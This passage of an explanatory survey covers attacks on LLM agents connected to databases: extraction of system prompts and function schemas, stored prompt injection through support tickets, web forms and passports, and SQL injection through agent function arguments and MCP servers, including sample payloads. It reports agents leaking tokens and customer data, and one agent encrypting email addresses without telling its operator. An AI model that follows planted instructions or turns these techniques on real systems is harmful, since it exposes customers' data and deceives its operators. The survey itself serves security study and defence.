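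The attack works only if the parameter accepts free text and the agent doesn't filter the argument before sending it. Xie and colleagues think the attack succeeds because developers have trained models to refuse open requests for their instructions in a chat. Filling in a required field looks like routine work, so the model is less likely to refuse.

The researchers first tested ToolLeak on imitations of the six products, which they made by giving five language models the products' system prompts from a public collection of leaked prompts. They therefore knew exactly what text each model had received, even if the collection was inaccurate. They made ten attempts with each combination of product and model. ToolLeak's output scored between 0.891 and 0.958 for similarity in meaning, where 1 is the highest score. None of the older attacks, most of which ask for the prompt openly, scored above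 0.70.

Similarity in meaning is a lenient measure for function schemas, because a call can fail if one parameter name is wrong. Xie and colleagues also measured how much editing the output would need to match the original, with 0 for a perfect copy. On the imitation of Cursor, ToolLeak scored 0.375 and the best older attack scored 0.762. On the imitation of Claude Code, the scores were 0.647 and 0.655, so ToolLeak came only slightly closer to the exact wording.

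The real products were harder to judge, because their makers keep most of the prompts secret. The team pooled all the sentences that any of the attacks had extracted and calculated how much of the pool each attack had found:

```
pseudo-recall = sentences found by this attack / sentences found by all attacks together
```

ToolLeak scored highest in 18 of 25 combinations of product and model. Older attacks did better in two. No attack extracted anything in the remaining five, four of which used GPT-5.

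ToolLeak scores 1.00 whenever it is the only attack that extracts anything, even if it extracts only three sentences of the prompt or the model made those sentences up. The team therefore read the output by hand and found coherent instructions and function schemas, with no sign of random or invented text. This makes wholesale invention unlikely but doesn't rule it out, because functions that a model invents usually look coherent too.

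Newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code put only function names in the prompt, not full descriptions. Xie and colleagues discuss this change as a protection against instructions hidden in the descriptions. It should also make schemas harder to extract, since a model cannot copy a description it has not received.

### Learning which functions another user has installed

An attacker can study a coding agent's built-in functions by running the agent himself, but he cannot see which functions other users have added. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain these lists in *ContextLeak*. In their scenario, the attacker publishes a function in an online directory and a victim installs it. The attacker controls the function's code, so he receives anything the model writes into the arguments.

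The difficulty is getting the model to choose this function and put the list into its arguments. Jia and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen-3-8B, to write suitable names and descriptions. The training program tested each description on a simulated user. The reward was higher if the agent selected the function, and higher still if the arguments contained more of the user's real function names. The resulting descriptions presented the list as something the function needed to work properly, with no open request for it.

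In the main comparison, the agent selected the function for 86% of 200 simulated users, each of whom had three to five other functions. In those cases, on average, 76% of the function names in the arguments were on the user's real list, and they covered 65% of that list. Lists of functions were harder to obtain than the user's current request, which the attack recovered almost word for word.

The figure of 76% is probably too favourable. The search for function names in the arguments covered only names that occur in the two test collections, so a made-up name that was in neither did not count as an error. The test also covered only names, and an attacker needs a function's parameters as well to call it.

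### Automated questioning

By 2026, researchers were using language models to do the questioning. In January, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Just Ask* that their program had extracted the system prompts of all 41 commercial models they tested. The project began when they asked Claude Code for its system prompt and got it. Claude Code's subagents, which handle narrower jobs, refused at first but complied after the researchers told Claude Code to question them more cleverly.

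The program has 28 techniques, all designed by hand. Half are single messages, for instance a request to reflect on the guidelines that shape the model's behaviour. The other half are conversations that start with a harmless question and work towards the prompt. To pick the next technique, the program gives each one a score:

```
score = success rate so far + √2 × √( ln(all attempts) / attempts with this technique )
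```

The second part is large for techniques that the program has rarely tried, so the program keeps experimenting while mostly using what has worked. It had 20 attempts per model. A single message was enough for 33 of the models. The other eight, mainly from OpenAI's GPT family, needed longer conversations, and GPT-5.2-codex took 11 turns.

The claim of success with all 41 models depends on what counts as success. Zheng and colleagues did not have most of the real prompts, so they checked whether a model gave similar answers when they repeated a technique and when they switched to another. They counted an average similarity score of 0.7 or higher across the two checks as a success. With a threshold of 0.8, the success rate falls to 73%, and with 0.85 it falls to 46%.

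A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. Eleven of the 41 models named a company other than their real developer, and six of those never named the right one, whichever technique the program used. These models are very unlikely to have had system prompts naming the wrong company. The researchers attribute the errors to training data that came from other companies' models. They graded only one prompt, Grok's, as verbatim. About two thirds of the results contained little more than a basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and honest, which a model could produce without any system prompt.

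The results were mixed where the real text was available. Similarity to that text was 0.89 for Grok, whose developer had published its prompt, and 0.94 for one of Claude Code's subagents, whose prompt other people had recovered from the program's files. It was 0.87 for Gemini CLI and 0.67 for Codex CLI, which both have public source code. The attack evidently works on some real products, but most of the 41 targets were models without an application and its functions around them, so the headline result is weak evidence about function schemas.

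Another study comes closer to the question. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, collected 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity and tried to extract them from GPT-4o:

| Level | Contents of the prompt | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A role for the model to play | 100 |
| 2 | A role, and either an output format or functions | 250 |
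| 3 | A role, an output format, functions and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4 | The same, with safeguards against extraction | 600 |
| 5 | Real prompts, many of them from commercial services | 4,000 or more |

A simple attack that asks for the instructions recovered less as the level rose. It also recovered less when the application showed the user only the final answer, hiding the model's reasoning and function calls. Function schemas may well be part of the reason for the decline across levels, but the prompts also became longer and gained logic and safeguards, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

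Li and colleagues then built a stronger attack. It starts from a template of what a system prompt usually contains and asks about one part at a time, using earlier answers to make each new question seem natural. A language model compares each answer with the template and chooses the next question. If the answers keep producing new words while the line of questioning hardly changes, the program treats the answers as made up and starts again from a different angle.

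The reconstructed prompts were 75% similar in meaning to the originals on average, but contained only 31% of their key terms, such as names, technical terms and rules. Across six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers, the share of key terms recovered ranged from 4% to 77%. The lowest figure was for SeeAct, which has exceptionally long function descriptions.

One of their examples is a warehouse stock-control chatbot, similar to the shop's, with functions to check stock, reorder a product and predict demand. The attack recovered all three names, with roughly correct descriptions, and the rule that triggers a reorder check when fewer than ten units are left. The reconstruction also included duties that are not in the original, such as supplier reliability and regulatory compliance. It still scored 100% for key terms because the measure penalizes only omissions. The additions would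 matter little to an attacker, who could test whether the stock-check function was real by asking for a stock check.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether telling the model to keep its instructions secret helps. Zheng and colleagues found that a simple rule reduced similarity by only 6% on average, and similarity rose slightly on Claude Opus 4.5. A longer rule that described the known techniques reduced it by 18%. Li and colleagues found that a simple rule cut the share of key terms their attack recovered from 50% to 15%, but similarity in meaning fell only from 81% to 73%.

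The choice of measure probably explains much of the difference. A vague summary of a chatbot's job can be close in meaning to the original without containing any function names. For function schemas, key terms are the better measure, and by that measure a simple rule does help. But Li and colleagues did not design their attack to get past such a rule, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

### Whether a function schema is a secret

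McCauley and colleagues call a leaked system prompt, with its function definitions, a blueprint for getting around a model's restrictions. In the schema of their imaginary bank, for example, `check_balance` has a user ID parameter that the model fills in. Anyone who reads the schema can then try asking for the balance of another user ID. The request will succeed if the bank's code does not check that the ID matches the logged-in user.

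Xie and colleagues used what they had extracted in a further attack that made coding agents run harmful commands. They learned the name of each agent's function for running commands and wrote it into their planted instructions, using the formatting of the agent's own prompt. The prompts also showed that Trae and Cline had rules about running commands and Cursor had no comparable rule. These details must have saved the team some guesswork, but they ran no experiment comparing the attack with and without them.

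Li and colleagues found that a basic prompt injection worked on 13% of their chatbots, and on 77% when the attacker included the extracted prompt. However, the attacker's instruction was also worded differently in the two cases. Prompts from an older extraction method raised the success rate to 41%, even though they contained less than 1% of the real key terms. A good part of the gain must therefore come from something other than accurate knowledge of the prompt, perhaps the new wording.

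Privacy is another reason to keep function schemas secret. Jia and colleagues point out that the functions a person has installed can reveal their interests, their profession or the organisations they belong to. This applies to a personal assistant with a medical or banking function, but hardly to the shop, where every customer uses the same two functions.

Others argue that developers should assume everyone can read their schemas. PortSwigger advises them to treat any function they give to a model as publicly accessible, since users can in effect call it through the chat. The application behind the function should therefore check access, and the model should receive only data that the least privileged user may see. In its guidance on system prompt leakage, OWASP similarly advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control.

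MCP servers are designed to send their function descriptions to a connecting application on request, as Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) explains. An attacker who can connect to the server can make the same request and get the exact schemas, without having to persuade a model to reveal them or work out which parts the model invented. A server can require a login first, but Akamai's *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern* reports missing authentication among the flaws its researchers found in MCP servers for databases.

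Some developers leave a sensitive function out of the list. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* warns that a server may hide a function from some users without stopping them from calling it. The server is an ordinary web service that accepts requests from any program, so a user who knows or guesses the function's name can write the call himself. In a training exercise that 0xdf (2026) works through in *HTB*, an internal MCP server has an undocumented function that returns the private key of the computer's administrator. The player needs a password-like key to use the server, but once he has it, he can call the function despite the missing documentation.

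The same mistake is possible without MCP. Suppose the shop's developer adds a `refund_order` function for staff and sends its schema to the model only when a staff member has logged in. The schema is not in the context of a customer's chat, so the model cannot reveal it there. But a former employee may remember the name, describe the function in the chat and ask for a refund. The Qwen and DeepSeek models tested by McCauley and colleagues tried to call a function that existed only in the user's message. With such a model, the refund goes through unless the application checks who is asking.

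Attackers can also succeed without the schema. Pedro and colleagues changed a person's phone number by asking in plain English. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) presents an attack that reconstructs the collection of documents or data behind a function by asking the agent many questions. The attacker uses the descriptions of the agent's other functions to steer the questions towards the right one. If he doesn't have those descriptions, his program makes up substitutes.

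Keeping schemas secret therefore slows an attacker down, though nobody has measured well by how much, and the developer cannot count on it. All the extractions described here were tests by researchers or curious developers, so they do not show how often attackers attempt them. The shop's developer could delete the table names from the description of `run_report`, but the model would then write worse queries for honest users, and a patient customer could still have it query the database's catalogue of its tables.

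## 2025: instructions stored in the database

A customer can reword his request to the shop's chatbot as often as he likes, but he can reach only the functions the chatbot has. Employees often have an assistant that has wider access and is closed to customers. In 2025, several groups of security researchers showed that an outsider can attack such an assistant without talking to it. He writes an instruction into a support ticket, a review or a web form, and the website saves it in the database. When an employee later asks the assistant about that record, the model reads the instruction and may follow it.

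Stored prompt injection is a form of indirect prompt injection in which a database row contains the attacker's text. The job posting planted in 2023 on a test site built by researchers was an early example. By 2025, a developer could use an MCP server to connect an assistant to a company's live database with a few lines of configuration.

### From a support ticket to a function call

Suppose the shop adds a support form. The website saves each message in the `tickets` table and shows the customer any answers from another table, `replies`. Employees get an assistant that can call `list_tickets()`, which returns the newest tickets, and `run_report(sql)`, as before. Both functions use the database account that can read and change every row.

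A customer complains about a late parcel. Below the complaint, he adds a paragraph that looks like a note to the support team's software, asking it to copy every customer's name and email address into a reply to his ticket.

| Step | What passes on | Whose rights apply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer submits the form | His text goes into a new row of `tickets` | The customer's: he may open a ticket |
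| 2. An employee asks the assistant to summarise the new tickets | The request goes to the model | The employee's: she may read every ticket |
| 3. The model calls `list_tickets()` | The customer's text goes from the database into the model's context | The database account's |
| 4. The model calls `run_report` with a query on `customers` | Names and email addresses go into the context | The database account's: it may read every table |
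| 5. The model calls `run_report` again to add a row to `replies` | The addresses go into a reply to the ticket | The database account's: it may change every table |
| 6. The customer opens his ticket on the website | The addresses reach the customer | The customer's: he may read replies to his own ticket |

In steps 4 and 5 the database receives two ordinary commands:

```sql
SELECT name, email FROM customers;
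INSERT INTO replies (ticket_id, body) VALUES (731, '...the list...');
```

The customer only opens a ticket and later reads the reply, and he has permission to do both. The application does everything in between with the database account's permissions, and the employee may see only a summary of the day's tickets.

Saving the ticket with a parameterised query would not prevent this, because the customer's paragraph contains no SQL. The database stores the paragraph exactly as typed, and it has no effect until a model reads it. Checking who is making the request doesn't help much either. That would stop a customer from using a refund function meant for staff, but here the request comes from a real employee who is entitled to look up any customer.

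Like the email attack on the job site, this one works only if the model can make further calls after reading the planted text.

### Trend Micro's database agent

The security company Trend Micro tested attacks on database agents in 2025. As Park explains in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, the company built its own agent, Pandora, as a proof of concept. It connected Pandora to Chinook, a sample database, which stood in for an application with both users' own records and restricted data. Pandora answers a question in four steps:

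1. A model classifies the question, to work out what the user wants and where to send it. The prompt for this step contains a table schema.
2. A model turns the question into SQL.
3. The database runs the query, with no model involved.
4. A model summarises the result for the user.

The user never sees the prompts for these steps, and Park did not expect the model to reveal them in response to the usual requests to repeat a hidden prompt. He turned to jailbreaking, which means wording a message to make a model break its own restrictions. At this stage, an attacker only needs an idea of how the service and its tables are connected, not the exact text of the prompt. In Park's example, a user called Daan Peeters finds out the name of the employee table.

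When the user asked directly for the employee records, he got an error because the prompts told the model to refuse. He got past this rule by making up several pairs of questions and answers, with his name in the questions and references to restricted tables in the answers. He also kept repeating that all the data contained his name. Two years earlier, Pedro and colleagues had defeated a written rule in much the same way, by imitating a session in which the model had already complied.

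The stored instruction takes effect at step 4. In Park's scenario, a customer service employee asks for a customer's purchase record. The attacker has put the instruction in a field that customers fill in, such as feedback or delivery instructions. The application copies the whole query result, including that field, into the prompt for the summary. The model then writes an email that looks like a security notice from the company's IT department instead of a summary. The email's link displays a trustworthy address but leads to a malicious site. The application sends the email to other employees, who have more reason to trust it than a message from outside. Pandora's query has already run by then, so the damage comes from the email function.

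Park describes another attack that reaches people who never look up the attacker's record. Some applications search by meaning. They convert each title into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and keep the embeddings in a vector store. When a user asks a question, the application converts the question too and retrieves the closest entry. An attacker can give his text a title that resembles a common question. At the shop, this might be a review called "How do I return a parcel?" with an instruction in the body. Until somebody removes the review from the vector store, the application may retrieve it for anyone who asks about returns.

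Trend Micro chose Pandora's prompts, functions and data, and no real customers used it. The tests are good evidence that such a design is open to attack, but they don't measure how many companies have built one.

### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025, researchers at General Analysis carried out a similar attack with software that developers were already using. Supabase hosts Postgres databases, and its MCP server lets an AI application query them. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes the researchers' account, in which a hypothetical developer connects the code editor Cursor to this server and asks for the latest support tickets.

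The assistant used a database role called `service_role`, which bypasses row-level security, the Postgres feature that limits which rows an account can see. One ticket contained an instruction for the assistant to post the contents of a table named `integration_tokens` as a new message in the same ticket. The assistant could read the table and write the message, so the attacker could then read the tokens in his own ticket. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, which replays the attack to test a defence, describes the tokens as secrets for accessing other services' APIs.

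The hand-overs are the same as in the toy shop, with tokens in place of email addresses. The researchers knew the name of the table they wanted. A real attacker might not, but could ask for any table that seems to contain passwords or keys.

Supabase responded to the finding on 16 September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), saying it knew of no customer who had suffered a data leak through MCP. It denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, but conceded that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. The finding and the response are compatible because Postgres enforces row-level security on ordinary accounts but exempts `service_role`, so row-level security gave no protection in the demonstration.

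Supabase had added options to make the server read-only, limit it to one project, and restrict which functions the model can use. It had also wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, and tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to mislead. Under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong", Supabase admits that such measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. Its main advice became "Never connect AI agents directly to production data", meaning the database that real customers use. It recommends giving the agent a test copy or anonymised data instead.

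The reply's author at first wanted to dispute the researchers' setup, but accepted that many people who build software by prompting a model have no separate test database. Those people are the least likely to follow the advice. They may also struggle with another Supabase recommendation, to approve every function call by hand. Supabase warns that users get tired of approving calls and that part of a call may be off the screen.

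Some evidence supports the first warning. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a page on his blog, describes a study published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their normal approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative, but the figure is low enough to cast doubt on manual approval as the main safeguard.

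Supabase now hosts the MCP server itself, which it did not do in September 2025. The first step in its setup instructions is to read the security advice.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", had published a simple test for this kind of risk a few weeks before he wrote about Supabase. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison warns against giving an agent three things at once:

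- access to private data
- exposure to text that an attacker may have written
- a way to send data out

An agent that can read untrusted text, access private data and send data out can follow an attacker's instruction to leak that data. Like Pedro and colleagues, Willison does not think a rule in the prompt can reliably prevent this. He is also suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. He advises removing one of the agent's three abilities. When researchers report such a flaw, the company usually blocks the agent's means of sending data out.

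The Supabase demonstration fits the test. The tokens are the private data, the ticket contains the attacker's text, and the reply to the ticket carries the data out. Willison points out that one MCP server supplied all three, whereas most attacks of this type need a user to combine several servers. According to Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, an earlier version of the same page, Supabase's documentation already recommended the read-only mode, which blocks this route because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. If the agent can also open web pages, for example, it can still send a token to the attacker's server by putting it in a web address.

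Trend Micro's phishing email fits the trifecta less well. The model reads the attacker's text and the application can send email, but the email contains no private data, so an assistant with no access to secrets could still send it. The planted job posting that changed a user's email address didn't need to send anything out, since the change itself was the harm. The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent that passes it can still do damage with a function that sends messages or changes records.

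### Commercial products

Other researchers demonstrated the same pattern against the MCP server of Atlassian, whose products many companies use to track support requests. Willison summarises the demonstration in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research* (2025). An outsider submits a ticket containing an instruction. When an employee asks the assistant to process the ticket, the assistant follows the instruction with the employee's access rights and can then return internal data in the ticket.

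The attacker may not need an account with the ticket system. Willison describes a test by the security company Zenity Labs in August 2025 that began with an email to a support address. Many companies automatically turn such emails into tickets in Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work. When a developer asked Cursor about the ticket, the assistant would, at least some of the time, follow the instruction in it to search the developer's code for a secret token and send it to an outside website. Cursor's makers called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to servers with trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with a support queue, which receives messages from strangers.

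Salesforce, which makes software for managing customer records, had to close two data leaks within about a year. In September 2025 Noma Security reported ForcedLeak, which Willison also describes. The attacker entered instructions in a public web form for potential customers. When an employee later asked Salesforce's Agentforce assistant about the entry, its answer included an image whose URL contained other people's email addresses. Loading the image sent those email addresses to the image's server. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one domain's registration had expired, so the researchers bought it and received the data. Salesforce corrected the list of approved domains and stopped its agents from producing links to untrusted ones.

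A year later, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, Zenity Labs again used text in a public Salesforce form to make an Agentforce agent leak customer records. The earlier fix had evidently closed one route for sending data out, but the agent still followed instructions in a form. This time the data left through DNS, the system that translates domain names into numerical addresses. Looking up a name sends a request to the server responsible for that domain, so an attacker who owns the domain can receive data as part of the name. Zenity reported the weaknesses, which it called SalesBleed, in June 2026, and Salesforce fixed them on 18 August.

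The parts of the trifecta can also be spread over several agents. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test that Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni ran on ServiceNow, a platform for handling support requests. An agent meant to sort tickets read an instruction in one of them and called on other agents to carry it out, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email. A developer who examined only the sorting agent might have thought it harmless.

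ServiceNow told Costello the system was working as designed. The company updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. Costello thinks only a human check would fix the problem, but acknowledges that this would defeat much of the purpose of automation.

### More damaging demonstrations

In 2026, Park's team, by then publishing as TrendAI, released *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, which describes three attacks on systems the team had set up itself. In one, a support ticket made an agent post secret tokens in a comment that the customer could read. The agent's Postgres server was supposed to be read-only, but a flaw in the server's code let the agent write.

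Another ticket made an agent encrypt every customer's email address, using Postgres's encryption functions and a passphrase chosen by the attacker. The agent ran unattended at regular intervals, reading each new ticket and setting its priority. It encrypted the addresses first and then set the priority as usual. It had standing instructions not to explain database operations, so the operator saw only a reassuring final sentence. In a real company, logins and password resets by email would have stopped working at once. The company might recover the passphrase from the database's log of changes, but Postgres does not archive that log by default, and a busy server may overwrite it within hours.

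The team got this attack to work on six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They needed seven versions of the ticket and could watch how the agent reacted to each. An outsider would usually see only their own ticket, and each failed attempt would leave a suspicious message that an employee could find. But if the company used a common agent, the outsider could practise on a copy of it.

For the remaining attack, TrendAI simulated a bank's identity check. A customer uploads a picture of his passport, software converts the picture to text, and an agent extracts the fields and saves them in a database. The attacker's passport contained a note that described his record as incomplete. The agent followed the note and copied other customers' passport details into the field for the issuing authority, which the website then showed the attacker to confirm. The note didn't name any function, so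 the attacker didn't need to know the function schemas.

TrendAI tried 200 such notes on 13 models, for a total of 2,600 runs. Most of the major developers had at least one model that leaked some or all of the data in response to at least one note. This result does not measure how often an average note works, but an attacker who can upload several passports needs only one note to work.

TrendAI blames the gap between the customer's rights and the agent's, which makes the agent another confused deputy. In all three demonstrations, the agent had access that its job did not require. For example, the agent that set priorities could also rewrite email addresses, and the one that saved new passports could also read old ones.

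Newer models may be harder to mislead. Willison also reports a test that Anthropic commissioned in July 2026, in which none of 720 indirect injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in the coding agent Claude Code. The agent was running in a mode that automatically blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, a check that a company's support assistant may not have. Willison would like more independent confirmation of the result.

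### Whether anyone has stolen data this way

Researchers carried out all the attacks on Supabase, Atlassian, Cursor, Salesforce and ServiceNow, and none of the accounts names a victim. In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way, though he expected something expensive to happen eventually. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are now developing tools for attacking AI agents with planted text, but this does not show that a theft has occurred.

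Park, in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, argues that the danger is real and notes that users had downloaded the flawed Postgres server more than 100,000 times. The download count does not show how many companies connected the server to an agent that reads messages from strangers, or how many of those were attacked. But Park also says thefts might go unnoticed, because a firewall that looks for malicious code finds only an ordinary message, and the agent uses its own account and approved functions. The shop's logs would show the assistant reading the `customers` table and replying to a ticket.

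## 2025 to 2026: functions that build queries from unchecked arguments

The attacks through planted tickets and job postings misused functions that worked as their developers intended. Other functions are themselves flawed. The shop's `lookup_order` has resisted SQL injection so far because its developer wrote a parameterised query. If a colleague hurriedly rewrites it to insert the order number directly into the query text, as the programmer of the old web page did, the query will still have a fixed purpose, but anyone who can influence the argument will be able to change what it does.

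In 2025 and 2026, researchers found mistakes of this kind in MCP servers for several databases, including two servers that Anthropic had published as examples for other developers.

### From the chat box to the database

A customer asks the chatbot about an order and gives its number as `A1042' OR '1'='1`. The model copies the number into a function call:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_9c1",
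  "name": "lookup_order",
  "arguments": "{\"order_id\": \"A1042' OR '1'='1\"}"
}
```

The application parses the arguments and passes the value to the rewritten function:

```python
def lookup_order(order_id):
    query = "SELECT status, total, address FROM orders WHERE order_id = '" + order_id + "'"
    return database.run(query)
```

The database receives the same query as it did from the old web page. The query's condition is true for every row, so the function returns every order in the shop. The application sends the result to the model, which may list the delivery addresses in its reply. PortSwigger advises testers to try old web exploits this way, through a chatbot's functions.

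The call fits the function schema, even with `"strict": true`, because the customer's input is a string. JSON marks the start and end of a string with double quotation marks, which the application removes when it parses the call. The function then puts the value between single quotation marks in the SQL query. A single quotation mark inside the value has no special meaning in JSON, but it ends the string in SQL.

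A developer could add a pattern to the schema that allows only a letter followed by four digits. This would block the customer's input if the application enforces the pattern. It would not work for a surname or a search phrase, because legitimate values can contain an apostrophe, as in O'Brien.

Unlike the old web page, the model may block a strange order number or tidy it up before passing it on. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. The attacker writes a complete function call in the format the application expects and asks the model to repeat it. The application cannot distinguish the repeated call from one the model composed itself, so it runs the function with the attacker's arguments.

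The team reproduced this with six frameworks for building agents. In their printed example, a small Llama model refuses the first request. When the attacker describes the request as hypothetical, the model produces the call and refuses again only after the function has run. A stronger model might resist more attempts, but the researchers conclude that a function should treat every argument as potentially hostile, even one that fits its schema.

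### A table name and a database name

AnythingLLM is an open-source application that lets people ask a model about their own documents. It also has an agent that can query databases. One of the agent's functions lists a table's columns and takes two arguments, `database_id` and `table_name`. Srivastava, in *I Found a SQL Injection in an AI Agent*, found that the code looked up `database_id` in the list of configured databases but pasted `table_name` straight into a query. The code for MySQL, PostgreSQL and Microsoft SQL Server had the same fault.

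A chat message was enough to exploit the flaw. Srivastava asked the agent about a table, but in place of the table's name he typed text that closed the quoted string and added a second query. The agent replied with the made-up social security and credit card numbers in his test database. On PostgreSQL he could also add commands that wrote to the database. He warns that an instruction hidden in one of the user's documents could have the same effect.

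Srivastava suspects that the developers trusted the table name because the model had produced it and presumably had information about which tables exist. The value never appears in a web form or a URL, where a reviewer would look for hostile input. He is inferring this from the code, but it is plausible. The check on `database_id` may not have been meant as a security measure, since the code has to find a database's settings before it can connect.

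Srivastava reported the flaw on 1 March 2026, and the maintainers soon fixed it. OSV's *CVE-2026-32628* (2026), published on 13 March, lists versions up to 1.11.1 as affected and gives a severity of 7.7 out of 10. The maintainers had changed Srivastava's original score, pointing out that the attack depends on the model passing on a harmful argument, that somebody must have connected a database, and that multi-user installations require an account. He considers this fair.

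Srivastava describes the fix as a textbook parameterised query. This is straightforward in PostgreSQL and SQL Server, where the function searches a catalogue of columns and the table name is an ordinary value. The MySQL version used the table name as part of the command itself, where a placeholder is not allowed, so the developer has to search the catalogue instead or check the name against a list of real tables.

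The same agent had another function, `sql-query`. Its description included an instruction to write only queries that read data, but the code ran any SQL it received. A user who could make the model pass on a harmful table name could probably make it pass on a harmful query too, and fixing only `table_name` would not prevent that.

A database name caused a similar flaw in the MCP server for Apache Doris, a database for analysing large amounts of data. Akamai researchers found it while using an AI-supported program to examine about 300 official MCP servers. The Doris server had more protection than most. It verified each user's login token, assigned the user one of four clearance levels and validated queries before running them.

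However, its `exec_query` function also took an unchecked `db_name` argument. The server put this argument's text in front of the query, and the validator examined only the first part of the result. An attacker could therefore put SQL commands in `db_name` and have the database run them.

According to Akamai, the attacker needs access to a client connected to the server. A model fills in the `db_name` argument, so a chat message could in principle carry the attack, but Akamai demonstrates it only from the function call onward.

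Apache released a patch on 30 December 2025, about a month after Akamai's report, and published an advisory in April 2026 that rated the flaw as moderate (Openwall, 2026). In June, Apache disclosed a second flaw, found by a different researcher. According to its advisory on Openwall, the server also pasted a database name into a metadata query and ran that query without applying the caller's permissions. An attacker needed a login unless the server's owner had disabled authentication. Version 0.6.1 fixes both flaws.

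### SQL injection that plants a prompt

An attacker can also use SQL injection to get an instruction past a filter and into a database. Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* describes such an attack on Anthropic's example server for SQLite databases.

The shop can illustrate the idea. Suppose that it screens new support tickets for prompt injection. A ticket starts with the status `pending`, and the employees' assistant reads it only after the screening program has changed the status to `open`. The function that saves tickets pastes the customer's text into its query. A customer writes a complaint, closes the quotation and supplies a second ticket of his own:

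```sql
INSERT INTO tickets (body, status)
VALUES ('My parcel is late', 'pending'),
       ('Note to the assistant: ...', 'open') --', 'pending')
```

The two dashes turn the rest of the line into a comment. The database saves two tickets. The harmless one goes to the screening program, and the one with an instruction goes straight to the assistant. In Trend Micro's example, the assistant follows the instruction and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

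Unlike in ordinary stored prompt injection, a parameterised query would help here, because the whole message would become the body of one pending ticket and the screening program could catch it. The attacker needs access only to the web form, not to the chatbot or the MCP server.

Anthropic's server is vulnerable because it passes an argument named `query` to the database without checking it. Trend Micro suggests accepting values in a separate list, rejecting any query that contains a semicolon and allowing only known table names. The separate list helps only if the model puts the customer's text in it. If the model writes the text into the query instead, the code can't tell the two apart. The semicolon rule would not stop the example above, which contains no semicolon, and it would reject a query if the model had pasted in a complaint that contained one.

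Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025. Anthropic answered that the server was an archived demonstration and therefore out of scope, and it planned no patch. Developers had copied the repository more than 5,000 times by then. Trend Micro thinks many of these copies are probably in real use. But a copy on GitHub may never run, and Anthropic had labelled the code unsuitable for production.

### Why "read-only" servers can write

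Anthropic's example server for PostgreSQL ran queries written by the model, as `run_report` does, but was supposed to allow only reading. It ran each query inside a read-only transaction, which it then cancelled. A transaction is a group of commands that the database treats as a unit, and PostgreSQL refuses any change inside a read-only one.

Datadog's *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why this failed. The server's `sql` argument could contain several commands, separated by semicolons, and the first could end the transaction. On the shop's database, the sequence would look like this:

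```sql
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY;            -- from the server
COMMIT; UPDATE orders SET total = 0;    -- from the argument
ROLLBACK;                               -- from the server
```

`COMMIT` closes the read-only transaction, so the update runs as an ordinary command and the server's later `ROLLBACK` can't undo it. A prompt alone could trigger this. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user claims to be preparing the database for a move and asks the agent to run a query exactly as given.

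An account with few permissions would limit the damage, and Datadog recommends one in any case. But the server reused its database connections, so one user's settings could affect the next user. An attacker without permission to change any table could still set the query time limit to one millisecond, and slower queries on that connection would then fail for everyone until the server replaced the connection.

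The fix was to send the query as a prepared statement and close the connection after every call. Prepared statements are the mechanism behind parameterised queries, but this one has no placeholders because the model still writes the whole query. It helps because PostgreSQL accepts only one command in a prepared statement.

The fix was slow to reach users. A researcher outside Datadog reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, two days after Anthropic announced MCP. Datadog reported it again on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, which maintained its own version of the server, applied the patch the day it received it. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May and archived the project, but did not update the packages that people download. In August, the flawed package still had about 21,000 downloads a week.

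Other servers try to enforce read-only access by inspecting the query's text. The simplest check is whether the query starts with `SELECT`. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333* describes an MCP server for several types of database that relied on this check, although the database driver accepted more than one command at a time. An attacker could start with a harmless `SELECT` and add other commands after a semicolon.

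ProxySQL, a program that sits between applications and their databases, had a stricter check in its `run_sql_readonly` function, which also searched the whole query for forbidden text. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-48774*, a `SELECT` followed by a command to rename a table still passed the check. The function then sent the whole string over a connection that accepted several commands at once.

Rejecting semicolons would not solve the problem either. A `SELECT` can call database functions that change data, and in MySQL it can write a file to the server, which was how the Neuron library's check failed. A list of forbidden words has to cover every command with a side effect, including those in later versions and add-ons. The check also has to interpret comments, quotation marks and unusual spacing exactly as the database does, or the database may run a command that the check did not recognise.

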